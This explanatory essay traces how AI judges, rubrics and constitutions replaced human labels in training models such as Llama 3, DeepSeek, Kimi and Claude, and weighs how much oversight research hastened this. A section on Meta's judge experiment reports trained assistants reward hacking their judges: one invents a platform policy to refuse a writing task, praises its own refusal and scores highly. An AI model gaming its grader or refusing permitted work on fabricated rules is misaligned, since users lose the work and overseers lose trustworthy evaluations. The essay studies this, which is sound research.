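In 2024, Meta still paid people to make the comparisons used to train its Llama 3 models. By 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek had stopped training a conventional reward model, and its models graded their own answers. Small research teams had published methods for training on a model's preferences by the end of 2023, but most people use assistants from a few large companies, which decide how much to reveal about how they train them.

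To compare developers' reports more easily, we can ask where AI feedback enters the training, whether it replaces human labels or only filters data, what the judge is given besides the answer (such as general principles, a rubric for the task or a reference answer), and which earlier work the developers name.

### Llama 3 and Tülu 3: a filter and a replacement

For Llama 3, Meta had human annotators choose between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on their choices. To control the quality of the training data, Meta also had an earlier version of Llama 3 rate possible examples, scoring general ones on a three-point scale for accuracy, instruction-following and tone. Meta kept an example if either Llama or the reward model scored it highly.

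When Meta used this filter on code, the judge rejected many answers to hard problems, so strict filtering at first made the model worse. Meta then revised answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, went further with Tülu 3 in November 2024, using AI feedback instead of people to compare answers. GPT-4o rated answers from several models on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, and the institute then trained Tülu 3 on the resulting pairs. Meta and the institute both used DPO to train on their comparisons, so the main difference was who or what had made the comparisons.

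### DeepSeek-V3 and its own votes

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits Anthropic more directly than competitors usually do. DeepSeek cites Bai and colleagues and says it used "the constitutional AI approach" for tasks whose answers a program can't check, with DeepSeek-V3's own votes as the feedback.

DeepSeek used three sources of reward, depending on the task:

- Rules. A program checks the final answer to a math problem or runs tests on code. DeepSeek preferred rules wherever possible because they are hard to exploit.
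- A model with a reference answer. If the correct answer can take many forms, a reward model decides whether the response matches it.
- A model without a reference answer. For creative writing, the reward model sees only the question and the response.

The reward model started from a version of DeepSeek-V3 that had learned only from examples. The reward model's training data included the reasoning behind each score, which DeepSeek expected to make the scores harder to exploit.

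The scores then went into a training algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which several other developers have adopted. The assistant writes a group of answers to one question, and a program compares each answer's reward, r, with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose four answers earn 2, 4, 4 and 6 points. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely. If the judge gave all four answers three extra points, the advantages would be the same, so a lenient judge does no harm as long as it can tell better answers from worse ones.

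DeepSeek-V3 was a somewhat better judge when it took the majority vote of six judgments instead of relying on one. Its score on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge prefers the better of two answers, rose from 87.0% to 89.6%. The largest gain came on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%. The best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7% with a single judgment.

DeepSeek took less from Anthropic than the name "constitutional AI" suggests. The report mentions "additional constitutional inputs" that can steer the model, but it doesn't list them or describe a stage of critique and revision. The remaining idea is to use a model's judgments as reward. DeepSeek discusses this under the heading "Self-Rewarding", the term Meta's researchers had used for a similar method earlier that year.

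DeepSeek credits its method with a large improvement on subjective evaluations, but doesn't compare versions of the model trained with and without the method. On AlpacaEval 2.0, DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0, about 20 points above the company's previous model. But the two models differed in many other ways, and the benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo as its judge.

For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, an older DeepSeek model wrote the example answers, but human annotators checked them. InstructGPT's contractors had written such examples themselves.

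In 2025, researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University described a more general judge called DeepSeek-GRM. It writes its own principles for each question, critiques the answers against them and then scores the answers. Anthropic's researchers had written the principles for Constitutional AI by hand, so DeepSeek-GRM automated one more part of the process.

### Rubrics for one question at a time

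A rubric can apply to a single question, while a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" can apply to almost any conversation. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a method in which a language model writes a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question. Each item has a weight based on its category: 5 for essential items, 3 or 4 for important ones, 1 or 2 for optional ones, and a negative weight for common mistakes.

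One example is about stones in the ureter, the tube between the kidney and the bladder. The essential item is that the answer names a CT scan without contrast dye as the most sensitive test. An important item is that the answer explains why, and an optional item covers how the answer states the final choice.

The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of such rewards, gives this formula:

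reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Each w is a weight, and each s is 1 if the judge finds the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. If the three items about the scan have weights of 5, 3 and 1, an answer that names the right test and states its choice properly but gives no explanation scores (5 + 1) / 9, or 0.67.

OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards also added up small judgments, but those covered how an assistant should refuse or comply, while the rubric here covers the quality of the answer. Both methods give the judge an easier task than rating an answer as a whole, and both let a developer see why an answer earned its reward.

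A fixed rubric can leave out something important, or stop being useful once the assistant meets most of its criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) deals with this by comparing answers during training and adding criteria based on the differences. This improved results by up to eight percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.

Alibaba combined several of these approaches to train Qwen3 (2025). It checked some answers with rules. For other tasks, an older Qwen model graded the response against a reference answer, which avoids marking a correct answer wrong because of its format. Where no reference answer existed, Alibaba still used a reward model trained on human preferences.

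### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described its use of rubrics in *Kimi K2* (2025). A program can check math and competition coding, but, as Kimi's announcement of the model points out, it usually can't check a research report. Moonshot wanted reinforcement learning to cover both kinds of task, and had K2 judge the second kind itself:

1. K2 first learns to judge from collections of preferences, some public and some made by Moonshot.
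2. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. Acting as the critic, K2 compares the answers in pairs according to rubrics and ranks them. The ranking supplies the reward.
4. K2 also attempts tasks with checkable answers. Moonshot uses these results to keep training the critic while the assistant changes.

Moonshot uses the fourth step to address an old problem with preference models, whose scores become unreliable as the assistant's answers change. The step ties the critic to some facts that don't depend on its own judgments. But getting better at judging math won't necessarily make the critic better at judging poems, and Moonshot's argument depends on at least some of the skill carrying over.

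K2's rubrics come in three kinds. Core rubrics express the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, such as clarity. Prescriptive rubrics are meant to prevent reward hacking, where a model earns high scores without doing the task well. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user, and another forbids explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff wrote the third kind for particular instructions. The critic must apply some rubrics, but it can weigh others against its own preferences.

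The core rubrics do much the same job as Anthropic's principles, but Moonshot's 91 references include neither the Constitutional AI paper nor MT-Bench, and the passage on self-critique cites no sources. The references do include Self-Instruct and InstructGPT, but Moonshot cites InstructGPT for a technique that stops a model from forgetting what it learned earlier, not for human feedback.

Moonshot used AI judges elsewhere in K2's training. To teach K2 to use software tools, Moonshot simulated thousands of agents, and a judge kept only the attempts that met the rubric for the task. Another model checked whether K2 had falsely claimed to follow an instruction. For safety training, one model wrote attacks, K2 responded, and a judge decided whether each attack had succeeded.

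Some of the evidence for the result came from more than 3,000 user votes on LMSYS's leaderboard, where K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall in July 2025. The ranking shows that people liked K2's answers, but not how much the self-critique contributed.

Moonshot's later model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), also used reinforcement learning for general tasks as well as for coding and agents.

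### DeepSeek-V4 drops the separate reward model

DeepSeek's 2026 models use the same basic idea as K2 but rely on it more. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company no longer trains conventional reward models, which output only a score and need many human labels. The training has three main parts:

1. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for fields such as math, coding and instruction-following. Each one learns from examples and then through GRPO.
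2. For tasks that are hard to check, the model that writes the answers also judges them, using rubrics. Reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to answer.
3. A single model learns from more than ten specialists. It writes its own answers and adjusts the probability of each next word or word piece toward the probabilities of the relevant specialist.

The third part replaced the final stage of reinforcement learning in DeepSeek's earlier pipeline. The judge's scores therefore shape the specialists that the released model learns from. A specialist's probabilities are arguably another form of AI feedback, since the released model learns from them which words a better-trained model would have chosen.

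DeepSeek reports that it needed only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations" and that the model's reasoning makes its scores robust. Its one-paragraph description of the judge gives no figures to support this and cites no earlier work, although the company had credited Constitutional AI for a similar method in 2024.

### Meta's experiment with judges that reason

DeepSeek's claim depends on whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2026), tests a similar idea.

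They needed a standard that they could apply thousands of times, so they used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in place of human judgment. The experiment worked like this:

1. Gpt-oss-120b graded answers from Tülu 3's preference data on a scale from 0 to 9. This produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to predict the grades. Some gave a number immediately. Others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned by imitating gpt-oss-120b's.
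3. Three assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained for up to 1,200 steps, with one of the smaller judges supplying the reward.
4. Gpt-oss-120b graded the assistants' answers to about 1,000 new prompts.

Before training any assistants, the researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. This turned out to be a poor guide to what happened next:

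| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Assistants' grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

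Every assistant eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward from the judge that trained it. When the judge didn't reason, this was reward hacking, because gpt-oss-120b gave the same answers poor grades. A larger judge only delayed the reward hacking. Adding rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b gave the 14B judge the best agreement in the table but didn't prevent the hacking either.

When Liu and colleagues read the highly graded answers, they found that the assistants had learned to deceive gpt-oss-120b too, so the high grades are weaker evidence for reasoning judges than they first appear. In one case, a user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The assistant, trained from Llama 3.1, refused, claiming that platform policy did not allow it to write text. It added a line suggesting that its response had ended, then a note praising the refusal. Finally,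 it made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

The assistant used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples the researchers checked. They rewrote the judge's instructions to warn about it, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the answers high grades. Moonshot's rule against answers that explain their own merits addresses one part of this strategy.

The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge. The assistant, which had 8 billion parameters and had learned to refuse writing tasks, beat the baseline model 89.6% of the time on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. It scored as well as some of the best models of the previous year. Kimi K2's reported score was 85.0%, though possibly with another judge.

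A second version used a judge that compared answers in pairs. The resulting assistant scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to the scores of OpenAI's o3. The assistant had learned to add requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as part of the user's request.

One plausible explanation is that judges without reasoning reward crude tricks, which a stronger model can detect. A judge that reasons like the stronger model would reject those tricks, so the assistant would eventually learn one that works on both. The experiment used small assistants, and the two trained from Qwen models scored much lower on Arena-Hard. It is also not evidence of how Meta trains its products. Still, it shows that a high score from a second, stronger judge is not enough to rule out reward hacking.

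Rubrics have a similar problem, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which tested a model that had trained on medical rubrics. The size of the problem depended on the judge:

| Judge | Change in rubric coverage | Change on physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge | +17.7 points | −8.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 points | −28.1 points |

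Doubao-lite made the gain look three times as large and hid most of the loss. It also favored longer answers more strongly. A company that tests its model with a relative of the judge that trained it could easily miss this. *Rubric Dropout* recommends tracking how often the training judge accepts a criterion that a stronger judge from another family rejects. That is sensible, but Meta's results suggest the stronger judge needs checking too.

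### Claude's constitutions, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revealed more than its closest competitors about the text its judges use. In May 2023, it published a list of principles for Claude, its commercial assistant, that was longer than the one in its research paper. Some principles drew on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, some on Apple's terms of service, and others on DeepMind's rules for Sparrow.

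DeepMind wrote its rules for people to apply, and Anthropic later gave versions of them to a model. The two companies had started working on written rules at least partly separately, but by 2023 a product combined their work.

Like the principles in the research paper, the 2023 list guided first the model's revisions and then its choices between answers.

Anthropic also tried letting the public write the principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), participants voted on rules for a chatbot and could propose their own. The website told them the company would use the results to instruct its chatbot directly. About 1,000 American adults cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), and the resulting constitution had 75 clauses.

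This constitution trained an experimental model, not the released Claude, although Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's own constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* later turned the public version into a benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, and language models judged the answers. The reverse had happened with Chatbot Arena, whose votes were collected for evaluation and then used as training data.

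The current constitution, which Anthropic published in January 2026, mostly explains what the company wants from Claude and why, and keeps firm prohibitions for a small number of extreme cases. A judge in 2022 picked the better answer based on one sentence. But a judge that uses the new constitution has to work out which parts of a very long document matter and how to balance them, which would have been far too hard for Anthropic's 2022 models.

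The constitution's role in training is also broader. Claude uses it to write material that teaches the constitution, conversations where it is relevant, and answers that fit it, and also to rank possible answers. Only the ranking clearly corresponds to RLAIF. Much of the rest is synthetic data, closer in form to Self-Instruct but with a different purpose.

### Seven models side by side

These are the answers to the four questions for the models whose developers have said enough:

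| Model | Where AI feedback enters | What the judge is given | What people supply | Earlier work named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | Filtering training examples | Short rating scales | Comparisons for a reward model | DPO |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | Comparisons | Four qualities to rate | Some of the prompts | UltraFeedback, DPO |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Reward | A reference answer where one exists; unspecified "constitutional inputs" | Checks on model-written examples | Constitutional AI |
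| Qwen3, 2025 | Reward | A reference answer for some tasks | Comparisons for a reward model | GRPO |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | Reward and data filtering | Rubrics | Some of the rubrics | None for the self-critique |
| DeepSeek-V4, 2026 | Reward for specialist models | Rubrics | A small set of annotations | None for the judge |
| Claude, 2026 | Training examples and reward | The constitution | The constitution; amount of other labeling undisclosed | Constitutional AI |

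Developers have moved from using AI judges to filter data toward using them to supply the reward, but they still use human labels. People increasingly write or approve the criteria, check a sample of the results or provide a small set of starting examples. Llama 3 and Qwen3 still relied on a reward model trained on human preferences, as in ordinary RLHF.

Only one developer besides Anthropic explicitly credits Constitutional AI. This probably understates its influence, because developers stop citing well-known methods and technical reports on large models have much else to cover. Academic papers give more complete credit. For example, a study by Liu and colleagues on how to train an assistant cites Constitutional AI as the source of RLAIF, MT-Bench for the use of judges in testing, and deliberative alignment as an earlier use of reasoning models as judges.

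DeepSeek credits Anthropic, but its use of the name "constitutional AI" shows only that its researchers knew Anthropic's paper, not that they learned the method from it. By the end of 2024, the name had become a convenient label for almost any training in which a model judges its own answers.

### What the closed companies leave out

The training methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest models, are the hardest to trace. OpenAI mentions new training techniques in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, and these could involve a reward from a person, a program or a judge with a rubric. For GPT-4, OpenAI had published one of the rubrics it used.

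Google was somewhat more specific in its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, an earlier model in the series that now includes Gemini 4. For safety training, it combined a reward model based on human preferences with a "critic", a prompted model that graded answers against rubrics. This is similar to OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-4, but Google didn't say which company, if any, it learned the method from, or how much of the reward came from each part.

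Even Anthropic leaves out much of how it uses AI feedback. Its system cards have listed both human and AI feedback among Claude's training methods without giving the proportions, although in 2022 the company published exact counts of human and AI comparisons. The constitution is public, but outsiders can't see the prompts used to make a model choose between two answers based on it, or how much that choice counts compared with other rewards.

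Because of this secrecy, most of the detailed reports come from companies that learned about AI feedback largely from publications, so their citations are a reasonable guide to what they used. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where most of the oversight research took place, could learn a method from a colleague or reuse their code without needing to cite anything. A history based on open reports will therefore tend to miss the most direct effects of that research.

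The other distortion favors oversight research. A company gains some goodwill by publishing a constitution or a new way to train safe refusals, and reveals little that would help competitors' models write better code or more popular answers. So the public record probably overstates how much AI feedback is used for safety relative to ordinary quality. Which distortion is larger is hard to say. Counts of human and AI labels by task would help a good deal, and companies could release them without revealing the prompts or the data.

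## How much sooner oversight research brought adoption

Oversight researchers were the first to come up with several of the methods that developers now use, but others might have done so a few weeks or a few years later. How much credit the researchers deserve for speeding up adoption depends on the length of that delay. Nobody can measure it, since we can't rerun the years since 2017 without the research, but dates, citations and careers put some limits on it.

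### The cases side by side

| Case | Date | Stated aim | Earlier work cited | Part that reached production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | Alignment | Preference learning papers from 2012 and 2014 | The whole loop, in InstructGPT and ChatGPT |
| OpenAI's critique models | June 2022 | Scalable oversight | Amplification, debate, recursive reward modeling | None confirmed |
| Sparrow | September 2022 | Alignment | LaMDA's safety objectives, debate | Some of its rules, in Claude's 2023 principles |
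| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | AI supervision, fewer evasive answers, transparency, speed | Amplification, debate, OpenAI's critique models | AI comparisons as reward, in Claude |
| Self-Instruct | December 2022 | Cheaper and more varied data | InstructGPT, self-training, distillation | Model-written tasks |
| GPT-4's rule-based rewards | March 2023 | Fewer harmful answers and needless refusals | Sparrow; Constitutional AI in one of two documents | The whole method |
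| MT-Bench | June 2023 | Cheaper evaluation | InstructGPT, Self-Instruct | LLM judges, mainly for testing |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | A large public set of comparisons | Constitutional AI, MT-Bench | Its rating scheme, in Tülu 3 |

Most of what developers now use as reward came from papers on oversight and alignment, while much of what they use for tasks and tests came from papers on evaluation and data. Critiques for human judges are the method drawn most directly from oversight theory, but there is no confirmed case of their use in production.

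### Being first, using it and being cited

Anthropic published the full training loop first, in December 2022. Scientists usually credit whoever publishes first, even by a day, but a day's lead makes almost no difference to people who later use the discovery. Anthropic published three months before OpenAI released GPT-4, which it had trained partly on a prompted model's verdicts.

Anthropic's use of the method to train Claude is better evidence of an effect. The research changed at least one leading assistant, whether or not anyone outside the company read the paper. It is harder to say what Claude would have been like without the method, since new human labels might have produced a similar assistant more slowly.

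Citations give mixed support for the claim that oversight research sped up adoption. Most of the 2023 training projects cite Constitutional AI, but among the later models from other developers, only DeepSeek-V3's report credits it directly. Tülu 3 has an indirect link, because its developers borrowed from UltraFeedback, which cites Anthropic.

An idea can become so familiar that people stop citing its source and forget where it came from. The sociologist Robert K. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation." DeepSeek's reports fit this pattern, since the company credited Constitutional AI in 2024 and cited nothing for a similar method in 2026. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 fits it less clearly, because its researchers may have absorbed the idea in the same way or may have thought of using a good model as a critic on their own.

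### Which origin later writers choose

Anthropic used a model's judgments in training before Microsoft's G-Eval used GPT-4 as a grader. G-Eval came more than two months before the MT-Bench paper, by Zheng and colleagues at Berkeley. Their paper popularized the name "LLM-as-a-judge", and writers usually trace LLM judges to Berkeley. For example, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings*, a 2026 survey, credits Zheng and colleagues with introducing the approach and coining its name.

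The approach also spread quickly. The survey reports that by November 2025, a keyword search of a large archive of language research found 650 papers on LLM judges, only 33 of which used them to evaluate text in several languages or in languages with little available data. It cites Chehbouni and colleagues, who argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly examining their reliability.

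Writers on training credit other sources. Lambert's textbook traces RLAIF to Constitutional AI, whereas Wolfe and the survey of reinforcement learning for economics associate the name with Google's later study. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to be a more consistent judge, so it draws on the history of both evaluation and training. It cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as establishing the evaluation method, OpenAI and Anthropic papers as the foundation of RLHF, and UltraFeedback for large-scale AI feedback.

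Yang and colleagues also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to support a general remark that judging depends on rules and context. That 2016 paper is about accidents in AI systems and has little to do with grading chatbots. A citation count would include this as a link between oversight research and LLM judges, but the paper probably had no effect on how *FairJudge* works.

The origin a writer names depends a good deal on their field. Evaluation researchers read about MT-Bench, and people who train models read about Anthropic. Both groups are right about the part they use, but neither account shows how much later the field would have adopted AI feedback without the work it credits.

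### People who changed companies

Author lists show a much closer connection among the oversight projects than their citations do:

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | RLHF, amplification and debate at OpenAI | Constitutional AI at Anthropic |
| Jan Leike | RLHF and recursive reward modeling at DeepMind | InstructGPT, the critique models and CriticGPT at OpenAI |
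| Ethan Perez | Language models that attack chatbots, at DeepMind | Constitutional AI at Anthropic |
| Nat McAleese | Sparrow at DeepMind | CriticGPT at OpenAI |
| Maja Trebacz | Sparrow at DeepMind | CriticGPT at OpenAI |
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate at OpenAI | Sparrow at DeepMind |

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic therefore each had people who had worked with the others' researchers. Because the three teams were closer to one research community than to separate groups, their arrival at similar methods was not independent confirmation that the idea was obvious.

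The university groups' papers mostly had different authors, and none of the six people in the table worked on Self-Instruct, G-Eval or MT-Bench. If a university group and a company arrived at the same idea, it is therefore more plausible that they did so independently.

Author lists leave out the many people who move between companies without publishing. We also can't tell from them whether McAleese and Trebacz brought a particular method to OpenAI or were simply good researchers it wanted to hire. The CriticGPT paper traces its core idea to OpenAI's earlier critique models, not to Sparrow.

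### Discoveries that came in pairs

Merton also studied "multiples", his term for similar discoveries that scientists make independently. Newton and Leibniz's calculus is a standard example. If Leibniz had never lived, mathematicians would still have had Newton's version. The difference a discoverer makes is therefore roughly the time until someone else would have made the same discovery.

For some kinds of AI feedback, removing any one project would hardly have changed when the idea became public. Unnatural Instructions and Self-Instruct, which both had models write new training tasks, came out one day apart. So did G-Eval and Vicuna, which both used GPT-4 as a grader. A day is too short to write a paper, so neither project in either pair could have copied the other after publication.

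OpenAI's critique paper had a model improve an answer with its own critique about nine months before Self-Refine did. Self-Refine was not a fully independent discovery, because Madaan and colleagues knew of the earlier paper, but their method came from the way people revise drafts and needed only a prompt.

Constitutional AI used a prompted model's verdicts as a source of reward, and GPT-4's training was the next to do so, about three months later. This case is the least certain, because OpenAI may have drawn on Anthropic's paper as well as on Sparrow.

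Merton's idea can also make a discovery seem more inevitable than it was. We notice when several people make the same discovery independently, but we have no list of the good ideas that nobody thought of for ten years.

### How strong the cost incentive was

AI labels were so much cheaper than human ones that universities would probably have adopted them even without oversight research. This argument is less convincing for large companies in 2022.

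Constitutional AI used 182,831 AI comparisons. At Google's later estimates of 67 cents for a human label and 6 cents for an AI label, they would have cost about $122,000 from people and $11,000 from a model. Saving $111,000 could determine whether a university group ran an experiment, but it would not have mattered much to a company that trained its own large language models.

Speed probably mattered more to companies, and both OpenAI and Anthropic gave it as a reason for their methods. After a rule changes, a model can relabel the data overnight, while contractors may need several weeks.

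The cost incentive also grew with the amount of feedback. If a training run produced ten million answers that each needed a score, human scoring at 67 cents an answer would cost $6.7 million, and the run would have to wait for the scores. RLHF avoided this by using a preference model to score the answers. But once developers wanted to use long rubrics or judge each new answer directly, human scoring became too expensive to be realistic.

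The simplicity of using a chatbot as a judge is a stronger argument that oversight research brought adoption only slightly sooner. A developer can turn a capable chatbot into a judge with one paragraph of instructions, whereas a preference model needs a dataset and a training run. Companies could start from the instructions they had written for contractors, and several groups tried LLM judges within about three months of GPT-4's release.

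But this argument depends on models that could follow instructions well, which OpenAI's alignment team had helped produce. Google's work on instruction training offered another way to produce such models, and the PaLM 2 models in Google's RLAIF study became useful judges without reinforcement learning. So we need to decide whether to take the instruction-following models of 2022 as given or to ask what made them possible.

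### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies ran into the same difficulty in the 1960s, when the government wanted to know whether research had been worth the money. They reached very different conclusions about basic research, partly because they covered different periods.

*Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the US Defense Department's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, traced the origins of new technology in 20 of the department's military systems, including the Polaris missile and the C-141 transport plane. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for technology that each system's predecessor had lacked. They asked the engineer who had used it where the idea came from, interviewed that source, and continued until they found the originator. They identified 710 "events", each a new idea and the work that tested it.

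In their *Science* article "Project Hindsight", Sherwin and Isenson compared weapons with similar ones used 10 to 20 years earlier. They found that only 10% of the innovations behind the improvement had existed when engineers designed the earlier system. The project's teams concluded that technology research had brought the greatest benefit, especially when the researchers knew what problems engineers were facing. About 61% of the research events aimed to meet a specific system's needs.

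But the teams counted only contributions made since the Second World War and had about three months for each system. In the final report, the author acknowledged that the study did not examine the role of basic science, and thought it very unlikely that people could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids. An engineer in 1960 would have learned that science at university and might not have thought to name it as a source.

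The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) responded to Hindsight's early results. It traced the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, without limiting how far back it looked. It found that all five had origins in "non-mission" research, which scientists had done without an application in mind. It traced magnetic ferrites, a material used in computer memory, back to work on crystals in 1895.

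Zachary Pirtle and Jared Moore compared the two studies in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). About 70% of the events in TRACES were non-mission research. Of those, 70% happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of research with a practical mission. A study that looked back only 20 years would have missed most of the non-mission research and a much smaller share of the mission research.

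Pirtle and Moore don't think the longer period made TRACES the better study, though. Hindsight covered improvements to existing kinds of weapon, while TRACES covered new civilian inventions. The TRACES teams also had more freedom to decide what counted as non-mission research. Each sponsor got an answer it could use, since the Defense Department paid mostly for applied work and the National Science Foundation paid for basic science.

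The same choices affect the history of AI feedback. A history that starts in 2022 shows developers replacing expensive labels with cheaper ones, and most of the useful steps look like practical engineering. One that starts in 2017 also includes alignment researchers who wanted to train AI on human judgments. Starting in 1952 adds Bradley and Terry, whose formula for comparisons had nothing to do with AI safety.

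RLHF doesn't fit either study's categories neatly. Its developers had a mission, but they wanted to supervise future AI systems, not build a popular chatbot. A Hindsight team would probably have interviewed the engineers behind a 2024 model, heard about UltraFeedback and GPT-4, and perhaps stopped there. The team might also have noticed that researchers moved between companies, since Hindsight found that ideas spread mainly through personal contact.

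Replacing human comparisons with a model's was an improvement to RLHF, while training a language model on comparisons at all was the more novel idea, so it makes sense to estimate the delay for each separately.

### If the 2022 papers had never appeared

Suppose the research behind OpenAI's critique paper and the Constitutional AI paper had never been done, but RLHF, InstructGPT, Sparrow, GPT-4, Self-Instruct and MT-Bench still existed.

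Without the two papers, model-written tasks would have arrived on the same day, and LLM judges for testing within about a month of when they did, because the developers of both hardly used those papers.

AI judgments as reward are harder to estimate. A reasonable date for their wider adoption is October 2023, when UltraFeedback and Zephyr gave outside developers a public dataset and a recipe. Without Anthropic's paper, this could have gone in two ways:

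- Developers quickly combine what they already have. GPT-4 is grading chatbots by March 2023, the RLHF recipe is public, and human comparisons are expensive. OpenAI is probably using prompted classifiers as reward already. The delay is zero to two months, or about one.
- Developers need somebody to show them that training on a model's verdicts works. Google's study and UltraFeedback both cite Anthropic's, and without that example similar projects don't appear until the middle of 2024. The delay is six to ten months, or about eight.

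The quick version seems about twice as likely, mainly because GPT-4's judging ability was so easy to discover and because OpenAI's design differed from Anthropic's. The expected delay is then:

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 8) ≈ 3.3 months

With even odds, oversight research would have brought adoption forward by 4.5 months. That figure is rough, but only quite unusual assumptions would put the difference at more than a year.

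Without Anthropic's example, developers would probably also have used more detailed rubrics and rating scales, and fewer broad principles. A public constitution for a commercial assistant might have taken another six months to two years, although DeepMind's rules for Sparrow could have been a starting point.

Without the oversight work, research on critiques for human judges would have been set back most, because OpenAI built CriticGPT directly on the earlier critique paper and no university group had a similar project nearly ready. But nobody has confirmed that these critiques are used in production, so we can't say the work sped up their adoption.

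### If nobody had developed RLHF for alignment

Now suppose the alignment work on RLHF from 2017 onward had not happened either. This removes the 2017 paper, InstructGPT, Anthropic's first assistants and Sparrow. It leaves earlier research on learning from preferences, GPT-3, Google's instruction training and the use of human ratings in translation.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, discussed why he had done this work and whether it had done harm. By his account, most machine learning researchers before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He wanted to show it was practical, because amplification and debate would need the same technique. He had considered using feedback from a program for the first project, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing.

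The work on language models took longer than planned. A 2017 attempt with an older kind of language model didn't look good enough to scale up. Irving then started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project with language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, and Leike succeeded him in 2021. Ryan Lowe led the part of the work that became InstructGPT.

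Christiano argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He thought that training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well as RLHF. He attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to OpenAI training it as a conversational assistant and making it easy for more people to use, at a time when few people realized how much AI had improved. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by only a few days.

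Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also pointed out that no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the meantime. He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. (He gave the time between GPT-3 and ChatGPT as a year and a half. It was nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

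Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good on his own. Habryka did not accept this as an independent case, because Schulman was also motivated by safety. Schulman had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and Amodei. Habryka wanted to see an RLHF team at an organization that Christiano's circle had not influenced.

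The record up to the end of 2022 mostly supports Habryka on this. DeepMind trained a chatbot with RLHF, but Irving was the last author on the paper about it. The best independent case may be Google's LaMDA. Its developers had a strong model, plenty of money and human labels for individual rules, but did not use reinforcement learning. Christiano could answer that Google's simpler method was good enough at the time, and that companies leave out RLHF only when something simpler works.

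Later experiments give a rough measure of how much RLHF adds to imitation. In Google's study, people preferred the RLHF model to its imitation-only version in 64% of helpful conversations, and Stanford's researchers found a gain of similar size. These are real improvements, but much smaller than the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Imitation and better underlying models must each have accounted for a large part of that difference.

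However, average preferences don't always reflect a company's main worry. Habryka stressed that RLHF made it easier to stop a chatbot from saying the kind of embarrassing things that had ruined earlier products. In February 2023 he pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had become hostile to some users, as an example of what companies would produce without RLHF, relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself a great deal and other models trained without RLHF did not.

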